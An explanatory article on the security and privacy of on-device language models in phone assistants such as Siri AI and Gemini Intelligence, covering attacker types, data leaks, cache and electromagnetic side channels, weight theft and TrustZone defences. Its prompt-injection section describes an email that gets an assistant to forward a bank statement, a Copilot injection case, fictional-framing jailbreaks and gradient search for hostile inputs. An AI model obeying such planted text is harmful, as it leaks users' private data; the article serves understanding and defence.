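# Security and privacy of on-device language models, and prompt injection

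## Language models on phones and who might attack them

A language model is a program that continues text. Most people use one through a website or app that sends their words to a data centre and displays the reply, but smaller ones now run on phones too. An on-device model runs on the phone itself, which also stores the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A phone assistant is software that reads data and takes actions on a phone, such as finding a hotel booking in an old email or sending a message. Its model may run on the phone, in the cloud (on a company's servers) or partly in both.

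Apple and Google each use one brand for both on-device models and cloud models that act on the phone, but the two kinds have different security risks. With an on-device model, private text can stay on the phone, but whoever holds the phone also has the model. Using a cloud model means sending the user's text to the company, which keeps the model to itself. Text written by a stranger can mislead either kind.

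### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. From a run of tokens the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinary software around the model picks one (often the likeliest, sometimes with a bit of chance mixed in), adds it to the end of the run and starts the computation again. A paragraph of reply takes a hundred or so turns of this loop. Written out, the probability that a model gives to a whole text is a product:

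P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", and each factor corresponds to one pass through the loop. All the earlier tokens appear to the right of the bar, whoever wrote them.

The model calculates the probabilities using weights set during training. *A Survey* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learns general patterns from a vast body of text, then trains further on smaller collections suited to particular tasks. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so an email that the model summarises affects its answer only as part of the context.

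Context is all the text a model receives for one answer. On a phone it usually begins with developer instructions, such as "summarise the message below in one sentence", which the app's maker wrote in advance and the user rarely sees. The user's request, if there is one, comes next, along with any material the task needs, such as an email, a web page or calendar search results. Some of this is untrusted text, meaning someone other than the user or the developer could have written it. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out that such text can reach the model in the same stream as the user's instructions.

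### Fitting a model onto a phone

Language models are hard to run on phones because of their size. At 16 bits of precision, each weight (or parameter) takes two bytes, so a model with 3 billion weights needs 6 gigabytes of memory just to store them, and the phone's other software needs memory too. Xu and colleagues list the usual ways to shrink a model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits; at 4 bits, the same model takes 1.5 gigabytes. Pruning removes the parts that matter least to the output, and distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Each method risks some loss of quality.

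Even a shrunken model is too big for every app to include its own copy, so the operating system keeps one and lets apps send it requests through an interface. On Android, apps request the model from AICore, the system component that holds it, according to the company blog of the software firm NineTwoThree (2026). Apple's arrangement is similar. RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, an account by security researchers of an attack on Apple's model, reports that, as far as the researchers know, neither users nor apps can access the readable weights directly. Every request has to pass through the operating system, which can therefore check inputs and outputs. But the researchers note that a model shared by many apps is also an attractive target.

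### What Apple and Google run, and where

Apple's first line-up, in 2024, paired an on-device model of roughly 3 billion parameters with a larger one on its own servers, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s new Foundation Models explained*. Apple describes five models in the third generation, which came out of a collaboration with Google. The basic on-device model still has 3 billion parameters. A bigger one, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion, which at 4 bits each would take up 10 gigabytes. To avoid holding all of that in working memory, Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, where a phone stores its photos, and loads only the parts a request needs, between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time. Flash is too slow to swap parts in and out for every token, so the model selects them when it processes the prompt and only occasionally changes the selection while generating the reply.

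Google's on-device model is Gemini Nano. Its newest version, Nano 4, comes in two sizes, Fast and Full (9to5Google, *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, 2026). Both derive from Gemma 4, a family of models that people can also run on their own hardware. The larger Gemini models, which power the Gemini app, run in Google's data centres.

| Model | Where it runs | Size the company gives | Main uses |
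|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Apple device | 3 billion parameters | general text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | newer, more powerful Apple devices | 20 billion, of which 1–4 billion active | dictation, expressive voices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | none given | general server work |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | none given | making and editing images |
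| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | none given | tool use, complex reasoning |
| Gemini Nano 4 Fast | Android phone | based on Gemma 4 E2B ("effective" 2 billion) | quick replies, classification |
| Gemini Nano 4 Full | Android phone | based on Gemma 4 E4B ("effective" 4 billion) | summaries, multi-step logic |

Apple's largest model derives from a version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Scientific American. If that is right, the model would need about 600 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, too much for any phone to hold.

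Apple's models are used in Siri AI, an assistant that searches a person's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about what is on the screen and takes actions across apps. Apple (2026) announced it on 8 June and began releasing it to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September (Apple, 2026). It requires an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. Apple said in June that Siri AI would not be available at first on iPhones in the European Union, or at all in China until regulators there were satisfied. *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* (Holt, 2026) reported that both matters were still unsettled on release day. The assistant launched in English, and Apple added more languages on 26 October.

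SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually* reports that Siri AI does most of its processing on the iPhone, that harder requests go to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, and that these servers keep no user data. Apple states that the search index and the App Toolbox, which supplies the actions Siri can take in apps, work entirely on the device. But Apple's list of models assigns "agentic tool use", which means choosing and chaining such actions, to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model that runs in Google's data centres. Both accounts can be true, since the phone can do the searching while a server works out what to do with the results. For its most demanding tasks, then, Siri is a cloud model acting on a phone, and testing Apple's on-device model does not settle how Siri would behave on those tasks.

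On Android, Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026, according to Google (2026). Nano 4 is much rarer. *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* (Li, 2026) reported in August that Google's list had seven phones, four from the Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables. Apps reach Gemini Nano through the ML Kit Prompt API, and Google says it can process text, images and audio.

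Gemini Intelligence is Google's counterpart to Siri AI. Engadget's *Google's Pixel 11 phones offer more proactive AI notifications and help* (2026) calls it a computer-use agent, meaning software that operates apps on the user's behalf. On a Pixel 11, a friend's message about a trip can bring up a card with the user's flight details, and a chat about dinner can bring up an offer to book a table. How the work is split between the phone and Google's servers is less clear than it is for Apple. Gemini Intelligence requires Nano 3 or later, so some of it presumably runs on the phone. Engadget also mentions that heavier use may need a subscription, which suggests that Google's servers do some of the work.

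The range of phones that support these features also keeps changing. In August, Keverenge (2026) warned in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* that older phones might not get features such as Rambler, part of Google's keyboard. By 10 November, Thirumalai (2026) had announced in *Gemini Intelligence* that Rambler and custom widgets were part of an expansion to more phones, including last year's Pixel 10.

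### Tool calls, sandboxes and permissions

A language model outputs only text, so an assistant needs a way to turn that text into actions. The developer describes the available tools in the model's context, including the details each one requires. When a task requires a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format for software to perform an action, such as sending a given message to a given recipient. Ordinary code reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Both small and large models can do this. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025) covers tool calls by both Apple's server model and its on-device model, and a framework that offers app developers "constrained tool calling", which keeps calls in a valid format. A valid call can still request an action that nobody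 wanted, so Google's *Mitigate AI risks in your app* tells Android developers that they are responsible for safeguards such as user consent and access controls.

Phones had defences against misbehaving software long before language models. The operating system runs each app in a sandbox, which lets the app read and write its own files but not other apps' files. An app must request permission to use the contacts, the microphone or the user's location, and the user can refuse.

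A phone assistant is useful because it can work across apps that the sandbox keeps separate. Apple's 27.3 test software lets Siri perform tasks in 16 of Apple's own apps, including Mail, Messages, Files and Safari, according to The Indian Express' *Apple 27.3 updates expand Siri AI to more apps, bring conversation summaries*. The sandbox still stops a weather app from reading the user's mail, but it offers much less protection when an assistant with legitimate access to the mail reads hostile text in it.

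### Four attackers

The attacker with the least access is a stranger who has never touched the phone and has no software on it. They can write an email, a calendar invitation or a web page and wait for a model to read it. RSAC's researchers assume only this access in their attack, in which an app uses Apple's on-device model to process emails, web pages and documents, and the attacker controls part of that material. The model may read the content soon after it arrives, because features like the Pixel's flight card respond to incoming messages without a request from the user.

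What an attacker can gain depends on what the assistant can access. Scientific American cites the programmer Simon Willison, who uses "lethal trifecta" to describe the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to transmit information. The new Siri has all three. An attack on an app that only summarises web pages can do far less harm, though it can still make the app show the user a false summary.

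A malicious app runs on the phone but inside its own sandbox. It can send requests to the shared model as any other app can, and it can use whatever permissions the user has granted it. It can also produce text that an assistant might read. Siri AI answers questions about what is on the screen, and its search covers third-party apps whose developers connect them to Apple's index. Either feature seems to give an app a way to insert text into the context of a far more privileged program. Xu and colleagues also warn of side channels, through which an observer infers what a model is processing from its power use, timing or memory access patterns. The sandbox should keep the app away from other apps' data and the model's weights, unless the app also finds a flaw in the operating system.

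A thief or suspicious partner who can unlock the phone already has access to the user's data, and the assistant mostly makes searching it quicker. The phone's owner may also be the attacker. Someone who wants the model's weights, to copy the model or study it for weaknesses, can buy a phone that contains them and take as long as they like. Cloud models do not face this problem from their customers. How well phones protect the weights is a separate question, but an attacker targeting Gemini Nano 4 can start with the closely related Gemma 4 models.

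A potential attacker on the cloud side may be the company that runs the servers, one of its employees, an intruder, or a firm that hosts the machines for another company, as Google does for Apple's largest model. Such an attacker can access only what the phone sends, not requests that stay on the device. Apple promises that no one, including Apple, can access requests to Private Cloud Compute, and it invites outside experts to check. Scientific American judged in June that users would largely have to take the company's word for the part in Google's data centres until Apple opened it to the same inspection.

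### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types this text. For example, a developer instructs a shop's help assistant to discuss only orders and returns, but a customer gets it to write his homework by telling it to ignore those rules.

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that the model reads for the user. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one message asks the assistant to forward the latest bank statement to the sender. If the assistant forwards it, the injection has worked, even though the user only asked for a summary. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security demonstrated a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is a cloud assistant for office work, not a phone assistant. A single email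 could plant instructions that Copilot carried out later, when the recipient asked about something else. Scientific American reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Later sections explain why a model would obey a sentence in somebody else's email.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training forbids. For example, a model that would refuse a direct request for weapon instructions may provide them when the user asks for them as dialogue in a thriller. The user gets what they wanted from a jailbreak, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim, and the forbidden act may be harmless in itself, such as sending an email.

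Google's guide for Android developers defines prompt injection as malicious input that tricks a model into bypassing its safety policies or performing unintended actions, so the term covers both kinds of attack. The two can overlap, as in RSAC's attack, where a stranger's text takes over an app's task and also gets past the safety filters. But the defences differ, because training a model to refuse requests for weapon recipes doesn't teach it to refuse to forward a bank statement, which is a legitimate request when it comes from the user.

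## How private data leaks around a local model

The usual argument for running a language model on the phone is that private text stays there. When a cloud model answers a question, the text crosses a network, passes through a company's servers and may remain in its logs, where an intruder or employee could read it or a court could order its release. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Samsung Electronics, which exposed confidential data to a cloud model in 2023 and then banned employees from using generative AI tools. Encryption hides the words on their way to the server but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack named Whisper Leak that uses packet size and timing to infer the topic of a conversation.

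An on-device model removes all of these exposures, as long as the request stays on the device. It does not protect the text from other software on the same phone, or from the rest of the assistant, which may send the text to a server even when the model doesn't need one. A stranger's message can also trick an assistant into sending out private data, which a later section covers.

### Indexes and caches

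An assistant can't go through ten years of photos and email every time the user asks a question, so other software processes them in advance and saves the results, such as who appears in a photo, where the user took it and what a long email was about. These files don't have to leave the phone, but they put a great deal of information about a person in one place, and only the operating system's permissions keep other programs from reading them.

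Microsoft's *Sploitlight* (2025) describes a way around those permissions on Macs. Spotlight, Apple's search feature, relies on plugins that each handle certain types of file. When a file changes, a background service passes it to the right plugin, which returns the text to index. Plugins can therefore receive files from private folders that the user has not opened to other programs, so Apple lets a plugin read only the file it receives and stops it from writing to any other. Microsoft's researchers wrote a plugin that copied the file's contents into the system log, where their own program could read them. That program had no permission to open the user's photos. macOS accepted the plugin without a developer's signature, but an attacker would still need to get a program running on the Mac first.

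The files within reach included databases in the Pictures folder that Apple Intelligence uses. They held the coordinates and times of photos, the names of people whose faces the software had recognised, past searches and details of recently deleted pictures. Microsoft adds that an attacker could get email summaries and notes written with ChatGPT in the same way. Any photo library would keep much of the photo data, even without a language model. The email summaries are more clearly a product of the AI features, and a summary of a private email is a second copy of its most important contents.

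Apple fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-31199, in March 2025. SecurityWeek's *Sploitlight* reports that iOS 18.4 also included the fix, but Microsoft demonstrated the attack only on a Mac. An attack on a Mac could still have exposed data from its owner's iPhone, because Apple syncs face tags and some other photo details between devices on the same iCloud account. The Mac security site Objective-See later published another Spotlight plugin attack, which used a bug almost ten years old and still worked on macOS Tahoe, the next version of the system. It exposed databases of user behaviour that can feed Apple's AI features.

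Spotlight matters more now than it did in 2025. According to Scientific American, Siri AI draws on Spotlight's "semantic index", which finds things by meaning as well as by exact words. Such indexes usually store each item as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Alhalawani and colleagues cite work in which Morris and colleagues turned sentence embeddings back into text. If Apple's index stores embeddings, it needs the same protection as the messages it indexes.

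### Requests that leave the device

For *AppleStorm*, Magid (2025) routed a Mac's internet traffic through a proxy to see what Siri sends to Apple. Siri accepts some connections only from servers with a particular certificate, so Magid disabled that check on the test machine. Magid works for Lumia Security, which has an interest in finding leaks because it sells software for monitoring companies' use of AI, but other researchers can repeat the method.

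Asking Siri for the time produced no traffic at all. Asking about the weather sent Apple the Mac's precise location, which pointed to the café where Magid was working, and a list of installed weather apps. One of these was a Windows app inside a virtual machine, a simulated second computer running on the Mac. The request also contained the title of a confidential document, which Siri had picked up from the details of audio playing on the machine. In slides for a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Magid sorted requests by where the work happened and what Apple received:

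| Request | Where the work happened | What went to Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, web search, article search, calculator | cloud | location, apps related to the topic, open apps, details of audio playing |
| Sending a message through Siri | on the device | the message, open apps, details of audio playing |
| Email and calendar tasks through Siri | on the device | open apps, details of audio playing |
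| Writing Tools (Apple's text editing features) | Private Cloud Compute | the relevant text |
| Image Playground (Apple's picture generator) | on the device | nothing |

Dictated messages are the most striking case because their text went to Apple even though the work happened on the device. When Magid dictated a WhatsApp message, Siri sent its text and the recipient's phone number to a Siri server outside Private Cloud Compute. The message still reached WhatsApp when Magid blocked the connection to that server, so the task didn't depend on it. Turning off the setting that lets Siri learn from WhatsApp didn't stop Siri from sending this data. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption couldn't protect the text from Siri because it begins only once WhatsApp has the message. Messages typed in WhatsApp itself did not go to Apple.

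Magid reported the behaviour to Apple in February 2025. Apple acknowledged the issue in March and said it would work on a fix. In July, however, it said this was not a privacy issue with Apple Intelligence and attributed the behaviour to the way other companies' apps used SiriKit, Apple's toolkit for connecting apps to Siri. That explanation fits Magid's results poorly, because iMessage, Apple's own service, behaved the same way, and so did a test app Magid built from Apple's documentation.

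Apple's published policy offers a better defence. The digital-rights group EFF notes that the policy tells users Siri sends dictated messages and recipients' numbers to Apple, and that Apple claims not to store the transcripts unless the user opts in. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* also states that Siri sends the device's location with a request if the user has turned on location services for Siri. So Apple had disclosed at least part of what Magid found. But few users would guess that a message handled on the device also goes to a server, or that Siri and Apple Intelligence have separate privacy policies even though people use both through the same assistant.

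Magid ran these tests on a Mac with macOS Sequoia, before Siri AI existed, so they don't show what an iPhone with iOS 27 sends. If Apple keeps its promise to retain no user data, requests sent to Private Cloud Compute leave no log for an intruder to find later. The text must still travel to the server, which has to hold it in readable form while the model works on it. Local processing avoids both exposures, which Private Cloud Compute can only reduce.

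The part of Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres is harder to judge. Bloomberg reported that Google licenses the underlying Gemini model to Apple for about $1 billion a year, according to Scientific American. Licensing the model doesn't by itself give Google access to Apple customers' requests, but hosting the machines might. Apple's executives have said only that the arrangement is separate from Google's consumer AI products and the systems that run them. Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that Apple's openness to outside inspection was welcome but limited, because consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code. Researchers can inspect the code for them, but only if Apple opens the Google-hosted part too.

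### What a processor's cache reveals

Text that never leaves the phone still passes through its processor, which other programs use at the same time. A processor is much faster than main memory, so it keeps recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache. The operating system stops one program from reading another's private data there, but a program can still time its own reads. A quick read means the data was already in the cache. If two programs share a piece of data, a quick read by one can reveal that the other has just used it.

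Gao and colleagues used this to eavesdrop on language models running on desktop computers. Before a model can process a token, it has to look up that token in its embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Anyone who knows which row the model read therefore knows the token. The attack goes as follows:

1. The spy program opens the same model file as the program running the model. To save memory, the operating system gives both programs a single shared copy.
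2. The spy removes the table's rows from the cache, waits briefly and times how long each takes to read. A quick read suggests that the model has just used that row.
3. The model looks up the tokens of its answer one at a time as it writes, so the spy gets them in order.
4. The tokens of the prompt go through together, so the spy gets them jumbled.
5. A second language model, trained for the purpose, fills gaps in the answer and removes false readings. It is helped by the steady rhythm at which real tokens appear. A third puts the words of the prompt in order, using the recovered answer as a guide.

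Across five models on an Intel desktop, the recovered answers were 94.8% similar to the originals, character by character, and the recovered prompts were 82.7% similar. For prompts of around 200 tokens, similarity fell to about a third, though Gao and colleagues still counted over 96% of these prompts as successes because the meaning was close enough. That way of counting makes the attack look more effective than it is. When they ignored the cache readings for the prompt and guessed it from the recovered answer alone, they still scored 95.8%, presumably because answers tend to repeat the question. The readings helped mainly with the exact wording, which an attacker needs to steal a name or a password.

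The attack fails if the spy can't share the model file, or if the lookup happens on a separate graphics chip. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, got around both limits by targeting the other end of the process, where ordinary software turns the model's token numbers back into text. The table for this step belongs to the victim's program alone, so the spy can't time reads of it. Instead, it fills the cache with its own data just before a lookup and then checks which part of the cache the lookup has overwritten. The smallest cache on the processors they attacked has 64 parts, called sets, and a token's number determines which one its table entry uses:

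set = ⌊(r × E mod 4096) / 64⌋

Here r is the token's number, E is the size of a table entry in bytes and the brackets mean rounding down. If each entry took 32 bytes, tokens 1,000, 1,001 and 1,128 would all fall in set 52. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens puts about 500 in each set, and one of 128,000 puts about 2,000, so the spy learns almost nothing about the word from a single reading. A long series of readings is more useful, because only some of the possible word sequences make sense. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to find the most likely sequence. To teach the model how a particular running program behaves, the spy first sends that program prompts of its own. About 250 prompts were enough, and this step took six minutes.

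GPT-4.1-mini, a language model used as the judge, rated between 57% and 87% of the reconstructed replies in a set of general conversations as having the right meaning. Those tests used recorded cache readings that the researchers had matched to existing texts. In a live test on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own computer, the attack recovered the meaning of the opening words in only 30% of replies. Even that figure may be too high, because the judge accepted a reconstruction that changed "fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome" to "cyanobacteria and fungi".

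Both teams tested only Intel laptops and desktops, and neither attack would work on a phone unchanged. Gao and colleagues' attack requires the spy to open the model file, which Apple's system doesn't seem to allow. Weiss and colleagues' attack requires two programs to run on the same processor core at once, which phone processors generally don't support. The spy also has to be able to send prompts to the victim's model, and this is easier on phones because iPhones and Android phones now offer apps a shared model to prompt. Nobody has shown these attacks on phones, but phone processors have caches too, so phones aren't necessarily safe from them.

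The defences all have drawbacks. Gao and colleagues found that giving each program its own copy of the model made loading 17% slower and used nearly a third more memory when several copies ran at once, and memory is already scarce on a phone. Weiss and colleagues suggest periodically rearranging the text table, which would force the spy to start learning again but wouldn't stop the attack.

### Leftover memory and radio signals

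An older leak was much simpler to exploit. Graphics chips, which can also run language models, have a small region of fast memory that programs use in turn. In 2023, Tyler Sorensen of the security firm Trail of Bits discovered that many of these chips did not clear it between programs, so one program could read whatever the last had left behind. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) shows how to turn the leftovers into a conversation. To choose the next token, a model performs one last multiplication:

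z = W h

The list h (the hidden state) sums up the text so far, W is a large table of weights, and z gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the researchers' test, h was only about 4 kilobytes, so it fitted entirely in the leaky memory. W was far too big to steal this way, but the attacker could tell from the leftover data which public model the victim was using and download its weights. Multiplying W by the stolen h then gave the attacker the victim's next word.

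The researchers demonstrated this on an AMD desktop graphics card, after replacing part of the victim's software with a version that made the attack simpler. On phones they tested only for the leak, using one app to write known values into the memory and another to look for them. Chips from Apple and Qualcomm leaked, and the affected devices included iPhones older than the iPhone 15. LeftoverLocals is the only attack in this section that researchers ran on real phones, where they recovered test data. Apple said its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes, Qualcomm released a patch for some devices, and AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that clears memory between programs.

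Alhalawani and colleagues tried to recover the same list of numbers without running any software on the victim's device. A working processor gives off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with the numbers it is handling. The researchers held a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, while it ran a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and trained a neural network to estimate h from the signal. In a simpler version of the attack, the network chose among only 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", and was right 97.2% of the time. For words that were not in the training data, the attack rarely identified the exact word, but the correct token was among the top 100 of about 128,000 candidates in 67% of cases.

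This is the closest of the recent experiments to a test on a phone, because the Raspberry Pi has an Arm processor of a type that phones have also used. But the laboratory conditions made the attack easier. The researchers fixed the processor's speed, recorded each of the 50 words more than 2,400 times and had the model give two-word replies, so that they always knew where in the signal to look. An attacker would also have to get a probe right next to the chip, which is harder inside a phone in someone's hand than on a bare circuit board.

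### Models that learn from personal text

If a developer trains the model on a person's messages, private text can also end up in the weights, an effect researchers call memorisation. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives the training text a higher probability. For example, if the messages include "the alarm code is 4719", training raises the probability of "4719" after "the alarm code is". If it raises it enough, anyone who gives the model the first part may get the code.

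In their survey, Xu and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that can reveal information about a model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If the model assigns the text an unusually high probability, that can reveal that it was. The answer alone can be sensitive if, for example, all the training texts came from patients at one clinic. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct training data from the model's outputs. The survey doesn't measure any of the attacks or defences it covers, so it doesn't show how easily the attacks would work on a phone.

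Assistants such as Siri AI mostly avoid the problem because they look up a person's messages when needed instead of training on them. It returns when a company wants a model to learn from its users. One common method is federated learning, in which each phone works out from its own data how the weights should change and sends only that change to a server. The messages stay on the phone, but the change can reveal something about them. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined changes from many phones.

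The combined model can still memorise things. Differential privacy limits this by adding a measured amount of random noise during training. Its guarantee compares two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except for one record:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, S is any group of models that it might produce and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of a result. Leaving δ aside, a result can be at most about 11% more likely with the record than without it at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8. A company that claims differential privacy without giving its ε therefore reveals little about how strong the protection is.

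The usual method adds two steps to ordinary training. The software first computes a gradient for each training example, which is the change to the weights based on that example. The first added step shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, so that no single example can have a large effect. The second adds random noise to the sum of the gradients, in proportion to C and large enough to hide whether any one example was included.

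Differentially private training also hides useful patterns, especially when the dataset is small. Noise that makes little difference when a model learns from a million people can drown out what it might learn from one person's few thousand messages. Shrinking the gradients reduces the influence of unusual examples the most, and a personal model is largely meant to learn a person's unusual words and names. The protection also depends on what counts as one record. If each message is a record, the ε for a secret that appears in ten messages is ten times larger, so at ε = 1 the bound on the probability ratio rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. Counting all of a person's messages as one record protects the secret, but a model trained only on that person can then learn hardly anything about them.

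Xu and colleagues also recommend differential privacy against side channels, arguing that noise obscures what the processor is doing. Noise in the arithmetic might blur an electromagnetic recording, but it wouldn't stop the cache attacks, which detect the table entry that the software looks up for each token. That lookup has to be exact, because any other entry would represent a different token.

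## Copying and protecting the model's weights

A company that puts a model on a phone gives a copy of its weights to everyone who buys the phone. It can encrypt the file, but computing directly on encrypted weights is far too slow for a phone, so the phone has to decrypt them to run the model. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of ways to steal models from devices, describes how attackers exploit this. Even if a developer encrypts a model several times, a readable copy eventually reaches the phone's memory, where someone who controls the phone can search for it. The sandbox stops ordinary apps from reading each other's memory, but a phone's owner can sometimes remove the operating system's restrictions.

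### How many apps leave their models exposed

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) analyzed 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. They identified encrypted models by measuring how random each file looked, since good encryption makes a file look like noise. In 602 of the apps (41%), the models were unencrypted, so anyone could copy them from the app's files.

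The researchers then ran apps with encrypted models on their own phone and searched its memory. They describe the method as unsophisticated, but it recovered readable models from two thirds of the apps they tried. Many apps license the same models from specialist firms, so 18 recovered models affected 347 apps. In slides for a talk, Sun and colleagues report that they contacted 12 major companies and five replied. Two of the five hadn't known about the leaks or their impact, and two understood the impact but had no good solution.

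The largest recent count found is by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *THEMIS*. They tried to extract the model from each of 403 Google Play apps, alter it and rebuild the app with the altered version. They succeeded with 327 apps (81%). This doesn't show that protection has got worse since 2020, because the total includes encrypted models that they recovered from memory.

Most of the models in these studies were small models for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. Apps can't directly read the shared language models that Apple and Google build into their systems, and none of the studies tried to extract those models. The counts are a better guide to what might happen to a language model that a developer ships inside an app.

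Apps that rely on cloud models have a different weakness. *LM-Scout* (2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models and found that 127 did not properly stop outsiders from using the model behind the app. An outsider can use this access to run up the developer's bill, but the weights stay on the server. The developer can also shut off the access, whereas nobody can recall weights once they have been copied.

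### What a thief gains

Copying the weights hurts the provider commercially, because a competitor gets the results of its research, data and computing without paying for them. Sun and colleagues estimate that a leak can cost millions of dollars. The loss is smaller when much of the model is already public. For example, a thief who copied Gemini Nano 4 would mainly gain whatever changes Google made to Gemma 4.

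Providers can try to make theft easier to prove. Huang and colleagues added a watermark, a secret response to particular inputs, to the apps' models. If a rival's model gives the same odd responses, the owner has evidence of copying, though the watermark doesn't prevent it.

The second consequence concerns the people who use the model. An attacker with the weights can search for inputs that make it misbehave. Suppose x is some text that the attacker controls and y is the output they want, such as a tool call that forwards an email. The attacker looks for an x that makes this quantity as small as possible:

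L(x) = −log P(y | x)

The smaller L is, the more likely the model is to produce y. With the weights, the attacker can compute a gradient, which shows which changes to x are likely to reduce L, then change x and repeat thousands of times. Without the weights, the attacker has to try inputs and check the outputs, which usually takes many more attempts. A later section describes an attack on Apple's on-device model that used text optimised using gradients.

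A cloud provider can limit and log those attempts, suspend suspicious accounts, and fix the model before an attacker finds anything useful. An attacker with a copy of the weights can search for months without the provider knowing. A successful input may then work on every phone with the same version of the model, although the surrounding text will differ between users.

A similar public model, such as Gemma 4 for Gemini Nano 4, may be enough to start searching for inputs that fool the model on a phone. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes earlier work that attacked models in Android apps by first comparing them with public models from TensorFlow Hub, an online library. An attacker would still have to test whether inputs that fool the public model also fool the one on the phone.

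### Running the model in a secure part of the phone

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, tried to keep the readable weights where even the phone's main operating system can't reach them. Their design uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the phone into a normal world and a secure world. The normal world runs the main operating system and the apps, while the secure world runs a tiny operating system and a few trusted programs. The hardware blocks the normal world from reading secure memory, so even an attacker who takes over the main operating system can't copy the weights from there.

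Existing software for the secure world suits small programs better than language models, which need much more memory. Llama-3-8B, a public model with 8 billion weights, needs about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, and phones have at most 24 gigabytes of memory. Reserving that space permanently would leave less for everything else. Reserving it only when the model runs is slow, because TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken blocks of memory, so the phone has to move other data out of the way first.

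In a simple version of the design, starting the model took 11.6 seconds, including 2.3 seconds to set up the software, up to 4.2 seconds to free the memory and 0.9 seconds to decrypt the weights. Processing a 512-token prompt then took another 164 seconds because the model ran only on the main processor. The neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for neural-network arithmetic, usually belongs to the normal world.

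TZ-LLM shortens the start by doing several jobs at once. A model uses its layers in the same order every time, so the phone can compute with the first layers while it loads and decrypts the later ones. The time to the first token of the reply, T, then depends mainly on the slowest job instead of the sum of them all:

T ≥ max(T_read, T_CPU, T_compute)

T_read is the time spent reading the weights from flash storage. T_CPU covers all the main processor's work, including freeing memory and decrypting, and T_compute covers the model's arithmetic on both chips. In a test with other software competing for memory and a fifth of the weights already loaded, TZ-LLM came within 10% of this minimum. After a reply, it releases the last layers first, so the protected memory stays in one block and the first layers may still be there when the next request arrives.

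Sharing the NPU is a security problem as well as a practical one. The software that controls the test board's NPU has about 60,000 lines of code, and any bug in it would endanger the secure world if it ran there. Wang and colleagues left most of it in the normal world, where it decides when each job runs, and wrote about 1,000 lines for the secure world to launch the model's jobs. Before each of these jobs, the secure code blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read the weights. It also checks that a hostile operating system hasn't repeated the model's jobs or changed their order.

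The tests ran on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer board with 16 gigabytes of memory, using four models with between 1.1 and 8 billion weights:

| Compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed of the rest of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The simple secure version | 76–91% shorter | 1–23% faster |
| An unprotected model that loads from flash for each request | 5–28% longer | 1–5% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | up to 8.5 times as long | 1–5% slower |

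The 8.5-fold delay is the extreme case, and the gap narrowed with longer prompts, where arithmetic takes most of the time. The NPU made prompt processing 12.5 times faster for Llama-3-8B, which would cut the 164 seconds to about 13. That is still a long wait for a prompt of a few hundred words, but a recent phone may have a faster NPU than the board.

The design would also suit some on-device models better than others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it loads every part of a model even when a request needs only some of them. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model fits on a phone because the phone doesn't load every part for each request.

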